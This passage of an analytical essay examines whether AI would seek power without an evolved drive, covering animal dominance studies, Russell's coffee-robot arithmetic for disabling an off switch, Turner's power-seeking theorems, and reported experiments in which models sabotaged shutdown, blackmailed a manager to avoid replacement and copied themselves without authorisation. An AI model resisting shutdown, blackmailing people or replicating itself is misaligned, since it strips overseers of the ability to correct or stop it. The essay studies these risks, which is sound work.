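The evidence is against the claim that more testosterone makes a person want more power, and Premise 1 is easily mistaken for that claim. In the thousand-man trial, a dose of testosterone had no detectable effect on willingness to compete, and Agha Mohammad Khan fought his way to a throne after losing his testes as a boy.

A circuit can be sensitive to testosterone while it is developing and later work with very little of it, and Pinker's phrase allows for this. The human trials gave the hormone only to adults, so they could not detect such an organising effect.

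The null results also do not show that people learn to want power or work out that it is useful. A critic of Pinker and LeCun might draw that conclusion and argue that a machine could do the same. But the wish for power could still depend on evolved circuits that respond to oestradiol, to dopamine or to no sex hormone at all. Hunger, for example, would still be an evolved drive if extra testosterone failed to make people hungrier. Black redstarts go on defending their territories when drugs block the action of testosterone, and nobody thinks they do so because they have worked out that it is useful.

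The null results therefore do not clearly support either side. Better evidence might come from people with complete androgen insensitivity, who have a Y chromosome and testes but whose androgen receptors do not work. If they wanted power as much as other people do, the drive could not depend on that receptor, before or after birth. The comparison would be imperfect, because their bodies convert testosterone into oestradiol and their families usually raise them as girls.

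The argument can also be made without testosterone. LeCun's 2026 version attributes the drive to our social nature. It requires only that evolution built the drive, since nobody has deliberately given a machine a primate's social instincts. His wording blurs prestige with dominance, though a person can crave prestige without wanting to control anyone. A more serious problem is that evolved instincts may be only one of several reasons to want power. The official who wants to run a ministry for the sake of her clean-water law has another, and her case bears on premise 4.

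### Elephants with and without a hierarchy

Premise 2 depends more on the animal examples, of which the elephants are the most carefully studied. In six years of fieldwork in a Sri Lankan national park, De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016, *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*) recorded only 75 interactions in which one female Asian elephant clearly gave way to another. They compared these with 264 contests among female African savannah elephants in northern Kenya, which researchers had recorded in fewer hours.

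The researchers tested for a hierarchy by looking at sets of three elephants. In a ranking, if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A should also dominate C. If C dominates A instead, the three form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Few sets had contests between all three pairs, so the researchers also counted partial patterns that must fit a ranking whatever the result of the missing contest, such as one female dominating two others.

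Among the Asian elephants, the mix of patterns was no different from chance (p = 0.64). The African elephants had a clear order, even when the researchers cut the African data to 75 contests to match the Asian sample. Age mattered in both species, but a younger female beat an older one in 19% of the Asian interactions and only 8% of the African ones.

Zador and LeCun were therefore right that these Asian elephants lack a clear hierarchy, but they left out African elephants. *Dominance rank relationships among wild female African elephants, Loxodonta africana* (Archie, Morrison and colleagues, 2006) found that in families in Kenya and Tanzania, older, larger females consistently dominated younger, smaller ones.

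Rank also extends beyond the family. Wittemyer and Getz (2007), in *Hierarchical dominance structure and social organization in African elephants, Loxodonta africana*, found a ranking, based mainly on age, among the matriarchs, the leading females of different families. Fewer than 3% of the pairs they saw compete had mixed results. They had expected families to treat one another as equals, because grass and shrubs are too spread out for any family to monopolise.

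De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference between the species to ecology. The Sri Lankan park gets about four times as much rain as the Kenyan site, the rain is more predictable, and no predator there seriously threatens elephants. A female who does not want to defer to another can feed elsewhere. The Sri Lankan females often split up, and many spent time alone, which fits poorly with the description in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* of females living in tightly cooperative groups. Their hierarchy may be weak because they can avoid one another rather than because they are unusually cooperative.

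Asian elephants do compete where they cannot spread out so easily. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, watched females at a reservoir in southern India, where falling water exposes a strip of rich grassland in the dry season. Contests between clans were frequent there, whereas researchers who followed three clans for three years in a neighbouring forest had seen just one. Females also clashed often within their own clans, especially in larger groups. These counts of contests do not establish that the Indian females have a stable ranking, but they make it hard to say that the species has no interest in priority over others.

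Human observers may also miss some signals between elephants. A scientist commenting on the Sri Lankan study for Mongabay (2016) pointed out that two females might settle their rank by scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely because they counted signs of submission as well as aggression and still found very few.

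The elephants support half of Zador and LeCun's argument. Both species are highly intelligent, yet one population has a clear hierarchy and the other barely has one, so intelligence does not explain the difference. But testosterone is not an obvious explanation either, because all the animals compared were female and the researchers attributed the results to food, water, predators and the freedom to leave.

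The evidence on male elephants is mixed. *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females*, a study of semi-captive Asian elephants, supports Zador and LeCun's contrast between the sexes. Their claim that males frequently fight is more doubtful. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports that wild males averaged 0.09 aggressive events an hour, about one every 11 hours. Aggression towards other elephants was infrequent even during musth, a periodic state in which a male's testosterone rises steeply.

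### Orangutans

LeCun's 2024 statement that orangutans have no drive to dominate is harder to defend, and it goes further than the 2019 article, which acknowledged that males sometimes fight. Adult male orangutans are either flanged or unflanged. Flanged males have large cheek pads and a throat pouch, and can be twice the size of unflanged males, which are fertile but look like adolescents. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) reports that flanged males either avoid one another or fight and inflict wounds.

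Scott and colleagues also recorded what happened in a Bornean forest when a second male came upon a male and female together. Flanged males were plainly dominant. They lost their place beside the female in 10% of these encounters, compared with 60% for unflanged males, and no unflanged male displaced a flanged one.

It is less clear whether flanged males have a ranking among themselves, because they rarely meet. The team saw only six interactions between them in 3,434 hours of observation, too few to construct a hierarchy, though all six were consistent with one. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues, 2023) found that dominance among flanged males at another Bornean site changed even over short periods and poorly predicted which males fathered offspring. This gives some support to LeCun's view that dominance is of little use to orangutans.

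Developmental arrest seems to be very useful on Sumatra. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* describes a locally dominant flanged male there who attracts females with loud calls and nearly monopolizes matings with a fertile female for weeks at a time. A rival that calls is likely to attract the dominant male too and be chased away.

The hormone data fit the 2019 article better than LeCun's later statement. *Low Testosterone Correlates with Delayed Development in Male Orangutans* (Emery Thompson, Zhou and Knott, 2012) cites earlier work in which flanged males had more testosterone than unflanged ones. In the paper's own sample of 18 flanged males in American zoos, those that developed flanges before age 14 had more testosterone than those that developed them later. So dominant males do tend to have more testosterone. But testosterone also helps build a male's body, and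 a male twice the size of his rival may win without a stronger desire to win. In the zoo sample, the presence of another flanged male at the same zoo made no detectable difference to testosterone.

Orangutans also count against LeCun's idea that a drive for dominance comes from living in a hierarchical society. Adult males spend most of their time alone, yet they displace and injure one another when they compete for something valuable.

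### Does dominance follow testosterone?

A few hand-picked species cannot show that dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. A proper test would measure all three across many species. Comparisons between the sexes are a rough substitute, since males generally have more testosterone. These comparisons are also relevant to Pinker's suggestion that a female-like intelligence would have no desire to dominate.

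Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026), in *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, analysed 156 records of who dominated whom among monkeys and apes, 99 from females and 57 from males. Male hierarchies were no steeper than female ones and no closer to a strict ranking. In a steep hierarchy, a higher-ranking animal almost always beats a lower-ranking one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all the measures depended heavily on how many contests the observers had recorded. A hierarchy's structure is also little evidence of how badly its members want to rise.

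Females can also dominate males. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* reports that females win an average of 82% of contests with males in solitary primates and 92% in species that live in pairs, but only 18% in species that live in groups. The pattern fits the idea that females become dominant where they compete hard with one another. Winning such contests is different from the tyranny and killing Pinker was writing about, but it would still be a mistake to treat the female primate mind as a model of intelligence without dominance.

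### Intelligence and leadership

The remark that power-seekers are rarely the smartest people is true in a sense, but it proves very little. In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for imperfect measurement and for samples that covered only part of the range. The link is modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation, but positive.

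Suppose that leadership and intelligence both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.27. About 5% of the top 1% of leaders would also be in the top 1% for intelligence, which is five times the share we would expect by chance. These leaders' average intelligence would be about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of roughly 111. Leaders would therefore rarely be the smartest people, even though smarter people were more likely to lead.

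Evidence from Sweden, where most men once took a cognitive test when called up for military service, points the same way. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found in 2018 that the heads of large companies scored about as well as doctors.

However, all these studies examined who holds power, while LeCun's claim was about who wants it. He told Perrigo that the desire to dominate has no correlation with intelligence, and gave himself as an example of someone who does not want to be anyone's boss. By 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds AI models. This is consistent with what he said, since a person may take charge of an organisation to get something built. Some clever people may also rise because others want them in charge,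 and some who crave power never get any. Research on leaders therefore cannot confirm or refute a claim about desire.

Even a perfect measure of the desire for power would not settle premise 2. If cleverer people did want power more, this could be because they had a better chance of getting it, and the drive could still be separate from intelligence.

### Where the argument is right

The strongest support for premise 2 comes from animals that Pinker and LeCun did not mention. Paper wasps form hierarchies and cockerels fight for rank, so a drive for dominance does not require much intelligence. The Sri Lankan elephants are considerably intelligent but have very little hierarchy. Together, these cases are good evidence that intelligence and the drive for dominance are separate.

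Pinker is also right about the more general point that intelligence does not determine what one wants. Many people who worry about AI agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, makes a similar claim in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It is therefore a mistake to picture a future machine as an ambitious man with a faster brain. Human rivalry is a poor model even for other animals, some of which compete fiercely in one season or place and hardly at all in another.

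But if intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, neither does it bring restraint or kindness. A machine's behaviour will depend on its goals and on what it has to do to achieve them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply to LeCun concerns the means, since power might help a machine achieve its goals even if it has no desire for power itself.

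## Whether seeking power needs a dedicated drive

Premise 3 is that AI systems lack the evolved machinery behind human power drives. This is plainly true in the narrow sense that they have no testes, no androgen receptors and no ancestors that fought for mates. *The Embodied Hijack* makes the broader claim that conversational AI systems do not maintain themselves and that their operation is not organised around preserving their own existence. The argument also depends on premise 4, that nothing else would serve the same function as the evolved machinery. To test premise 4, we first have to know what that function is.

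### A goal and its regulator

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about. A regulator sets when the agent pursues the goal and how hard. In a central heating system, keeping the house at 20 degrees is the goal, and the timer that runs the boiler only in the morning and evening is a regulator. If the timer breaks, the system may still heat the house, perhaps all night.

In adult animals, testosterone seems mostly to regulate how they compete. House sparrows, black redstarts and song sparrows all still tried to hold a nest site or territory when the hormone was low or blocked. The hormone affected how long they persisted, or how they divided their time between competing and feeding chicks.

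The label does not fit every finding. Some rodents find testosterone itself rewarding, so the hormone can also change what an animal wants. Cichlids born lacking both androgen receptors never attack, which suggests that androgens may help build the circuits for fighting.

Even so, an AI's lack of a regulator like testosterone is poor evidence that it doesn't seek power, and could even be a reason for concern. A fall in testosterone normally helps a male house sparrow switch from competing to feeding his chicks. An AI that sought power for some other reason would have nothing similar to restrain it unless its designers supplied a substitute.

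### A function and its mechanism

A function is what something does, and a mechanism is how it does it. Animals use different mechanisms for the same function when they compete. Juvenile hormone rises in competing paper wasps much as testosterone does in some vertebrates, and a male song sparrow's winter aggression seems to depend on oestradiol made in his brain.

Testosterone is a mechanism, and its main function in adults is to adjust competition to circumstances. Evidence that machines lack hormones and primate circuits supports premise 3, which is about mechanisms, but not premise 4, which is about functions. A machine could still do what those circuits do in another way, most obviously by reasoning.

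### Why evolution would build a drive at all

If high rank is useful, why would an animal need a special desire for it? According to *Instrumental succession*, natural selection shaped the pursuit of intermediate goals to serve the final goal of reproduction. This does not explain why selection made animals want the intermediate goals for their own sake.

LeCun suggested one explanation in 2019, when he and Zador debated their article with Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, in which LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. If so, an animal that merely understood the value of rank would not have competed hard enough for it, and selection had to add a desire for it.

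Flanged male orangutans displace and wound their rivals, so he was wrong to cite orangutans as apes that do not dominate one another. Even a peaceful solitary ape would be weak evidence, because an animal that seldom meets others gains little by ranking above them. Everyday human experience supports him better, since patients who have lost their appetite may know that they need to eat and still eat too little.

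Another explanation is that the drive substitutes for a calculation the animal cannot make. A cockerel cannot work out that winning a fight this month will give him more descendants next year, because he has no concept of descendants. But cockerels that liked winning left more descendants, so selection spread the liking over many generations. An agent that could make the calculation itself would not need the liking. For example, people pursue money because they understand what it buys, although none of our distant ancestors evolved to want it. The example is imperfect because money also brings status, so evolved drives may be part of the motivation.

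These explanations make different predictions about a good planner with no built-in wish for power. If instrumental reasons are inherently weak motives, it will pursue control half-heartedly however well it plans. If the drive is a substitute for foresight, it will pursue control harder as its planning improves, provided control helps it reach its goals.

Observing animals can hardly settle whether seeking power needs a dedicated drive, because any animal that competes for rank may already have one. Researchers could recruit people with little wish for power, give them a task they care about, and randomly assign whether the task requires taking charge of others. If these people sought control as hard as people who enjoy it, that would cast serious doubt on LeCun's view. AI systems allow a more controlled test. Researchers can hold a system's objective fixed, vary how well it plans and how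 much taking control would help it meet that objective, and count how often it takes control.

The answer may also differ between people and machines. The patient eats too little because human action depends on feelings that respond only partly to reasoning. An agent that simply chooses the action with the highest expected value would not neglect a useful step in this way, because it weighs each step by how much the step adds to that value.

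### The coffee robot

In the Facebook debate, Russell described such an agent, a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

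A milder version, in which the robot can only disable its own off switch, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, the chance that someone switches the robot off first is 0.1, and disabling the switch costs 0.01 in time and effort. The expected values are:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot therefore disables the switch. With these figures, it would do so whenever the chance of being switched off was above 1%.

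LeCun's remark about weak subgoals is partly right. The robot gains 0.1 and loses 0.01 by disabling the switch, while the coffee is worth 1. As LeCun pointed out, the subgoal also disappears once the coffee has arrived, and then anyone can turn the robot off. But a weak subgoal can still determine what the robot does, because the gain only has to exceed the loss of 0.01.

LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes. We can add such a term as a penalty, k, for disabling the switch:

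disable the switch: 0.99 − k

If k is 0.05, disabling the switch is still better, at 0.94 to 0.90. Once k exceeds 0.09, the robot leaves the switch alone. In this example a simple term solves the problem, and any sensible designer would include it.

The penalty k is harder to choose when the designer does not know what the robot will face. Suppose that switching the robot off this morning would prevent the next 100 deliveries instead of one. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 90 and disabling it 99.99 − k, so the penalty has to exceed 9.99. A penalty of 0.2, which seemed ample for a single cup, would be far too small. The penalty also covers only disabling the switch. The robot could instead lock the kitchen door or talk the person out of pressing the switch, and each of these would need its own penalty.

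Russell answered that there is no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. He said that Facebook had given an enormously powerful system the wrong objective when it maximised clicks. LeCun replied that the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, and that designers must always be able to do this. But the coffee robot's present objective gives it as much reason to prevent an update as to prevent a shutdown, because it will deliver no more coffee if someone reprograms it to make tea.

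Russell would rather make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that a person will switch it off only when the delivery would do harm, and a harmful delivery counts as −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, but disabling it is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.79. The robot leaves the switch working because the person who controls it has useful information. This works only while the robot trusts that person's judgement more than its own.

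Zador objected that attacking people is a possible but unlikely solution to the robot's problem. A robot that is not all-powerful risks retaliation, and an all-powerful one could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its switch. In the milder version, retaliation would raise the penalty for disabling the switch, and if the penalty exceeded 0.10, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. The objection is sound for weak machines but less reassuring for strong ones. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

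Tarsney's conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fits both sides of this exchange. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

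### Turner's theorem

One toy example cannot show what most goals would favour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general result, partly to test the suspicion that people worry about power-seeking machines because they think of machines as people. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

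They defined an agent's power in a given state as its ability to achieve a range of goals. In simplified form:

power = the best reward per step the agent can obtain from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

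The theorem is about shuffling rewards among states. If an agent can end up in one "off" state or either of two "on" states, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to those states. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will stay on. With 99 "on" states and 100 different rewards, "off" would be best in only 1% of the shuffles.

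Turner and colleagues proved the general version. Under certain conditions, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many ways of shuffling rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so reward-maximising agents tend to avoid it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result for a toy environment, from at least half of the shuffles to at least three-quarters. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

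The 2019 paper acknowledges that its theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, while real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. It also acknowledges that designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random. The researchers only conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

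Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem gives even less basis for a forecast. Something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, which counting reward functions cannot do.

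Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If real machines would go there, designers have an easy fix. But a capable agent might see that Dreamland's states are much alike and stay out, in which case counting states is a bad guide to its behaviour.

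I find nothing in the theorem that answers this.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, because how an agent's values would look after being shuffled is little evidence of the values it is likely to have. The objection does not apply to the coffee robot, whose behaviour follows from one stated goal. Premise 4 is therefore too strong, because a goal and the ability to plan can together give an agent a reason to take control without a dedicated drive.

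Whether real systems act on such reasons depends on what they learn. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave good moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a task and the means to act.

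### What training can put in

LeCun says people will not hardwire a desire for domination into machines. Nearly all engineers probably won't, but they hardwire very little of a modern language model's behaviour. The model learns to predict vast amounts of human text, and further training then rewards it for outputs that score well.

The people who wrote the text that language models learn from had primate brains. They left memoirs of political struggle, novels about ambitious courtiers and stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a model that learns to continue such texts could reproduce the behaviour in them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, uses this to explain why language models sometimes seem to deceive or threaten people. A model continuing a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write, just as it writes declarations of love when continuing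 a romance.

Boudry finds this reassuring, because the model has no interests of its own to serve. It is less reassuring when the model can send emails or run programs, since a copied threat can do as much damage as a sincere one. But human writing is also full of restraint, kindness and disapproval of tyrants, and a model can learn these too.

Rewards can produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It pursued keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests. Natural selection may have done something similar when it made rank desirable in itself. If training often rewarded a system for gaining access or resources, it might learn to seek them even when they had no use.

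No one has shown that this happens with power on a large scale. Thorstad points out that many of the clearest examples involve very simple systems, and he expects broad training to make such errors rarer. A language model, unlike the key-collecting agent, can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

### Breeding machines or letting them go feral

Natural selection might also recreate a dedicated drive for power in AI systems. It requires that individuals vary, that some leave more successors than others, and that successors resemble the individuals they came from. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet these conditions, and that selection will therefore favour selfish and power-hungry ones.

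In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds became meek. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI companies decide which systems to copy, change or abandon, and they have good reason to abandon one that tries to seize power. Competition need not undermine this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish accidents.

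The two philosophers do not claim that everything domesticated is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select machines for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

Boudry and Friederich's case is weaker where a system understands how people are selecting it, because it could behave meekly until the selection was over. They answer that such deception already seems to presuppose selfishness, but the coffee robot is a counterexample. Its only goal is coffee, yet if it expects its makers to scrap it for tampering with the switch, it has a reason to behave well during inspections. Boudry and Friederich treat instrumental reasoning as outside the scope of their paper. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says only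 that the argument from instrumental reasoning rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected.

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels challenged the comparison with dogs in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not. In ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One example is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

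Some researchers argue that breeding AI systems could also go wrong. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait weakened the farmers' control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Imperfect control adds another danger, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing would favour the systems best able to evade those attempts, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

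Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. The example supports the idea that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate, but it is a poor test of control, because a chess program chooses moves on a board and cannot reach its own off switch. His argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine is stronger. This system rewrites its own code and keeps promising versions, and the PNAS paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its versions survive by doing well on coding tests that people chose.

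The dispute continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that relying on behaviour carries some risk but notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. He also distinguishes the narrow targets of AI systems from the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include staying alive. He writes that a language model will sit idle for ever if nobody asks it anything.

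That is true of an idle model, but people now give AI agents long tasks, and the coffee robot's reason to avoid shutdown arises during a task. Boudry has the stronger argument about evolution for now, since people still choose which systems survive. The two sides disagree about how long that will last, but both want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild.

### What language models have done in tests

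Experiments on language models offer some direct evidence. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, built a test much like the coffee robot's problem. A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it had enough access to interfere.

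Small changes in wording made a large difference to how often models prevented shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when the researchers added an instruction to allow it. They later extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the models had conflicting orders, since the researchers had also told them to complete the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by stating clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then stopped interfering. The success of this simple safeguard supports LeCun, but a slightly different one had not worked reliably, which gives Russell some support. Another possible explanation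 is that training had rewarded the models for getting past obstacles to a solution, and they treated the shutdown as another obstacle.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In its best-known scenario, the model learned that a manager planned to replace it and found private information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the manager in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. None of the models did so when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

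The scenario was contrived, with a convenient secret and few other options, so the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. In a variation, Claude Opus 4 applied pressure in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing a part, though it could have followed the pattern of a story without recognising it as one.

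In another variation, which tests more directly whether the behaviour was instrumental, the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goals. A coffee robot would have no reason to resist a successor that delivered the coffee equally well, yet some models still applied pressure. They may have ignored or doubted the information. Or they may have learned, from human text or from training, to resist replacement for its own sake, which would be closer to a drive than to a calculation.

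Müller and colleagues cite studies of self-copying as a sign that uncontrolled evolution is becoming possible. In a 2025 study, Xudong Pan and colleagues found that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a working copy of themselves. Most of this evidence concerns ability, and copying itself on request doesn't show that a system wants to spread. But Pan and colleagues also reported that some systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), which Müller and colleagues also cite, reports unauthorised copying through security weaknesses in other computers.

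None of these experiments distinguishes LeCun's view of instrumental motives from the idea that drives stand in for foresight. The models differed in both training and planning ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. A better experiment would train systems that differ mainly in how well they plan, give them the same task, and vary both the value of finishing it and the penalty for interfering with a shutdown. If the systems calculate as the coffee robot does, they should stop interfering at about the point where the penalty outweighs the expected benefit, and they should not interfere at all when a successor will finish the job. If they have learned something more like a drive, some interference should remain even under those conditions.
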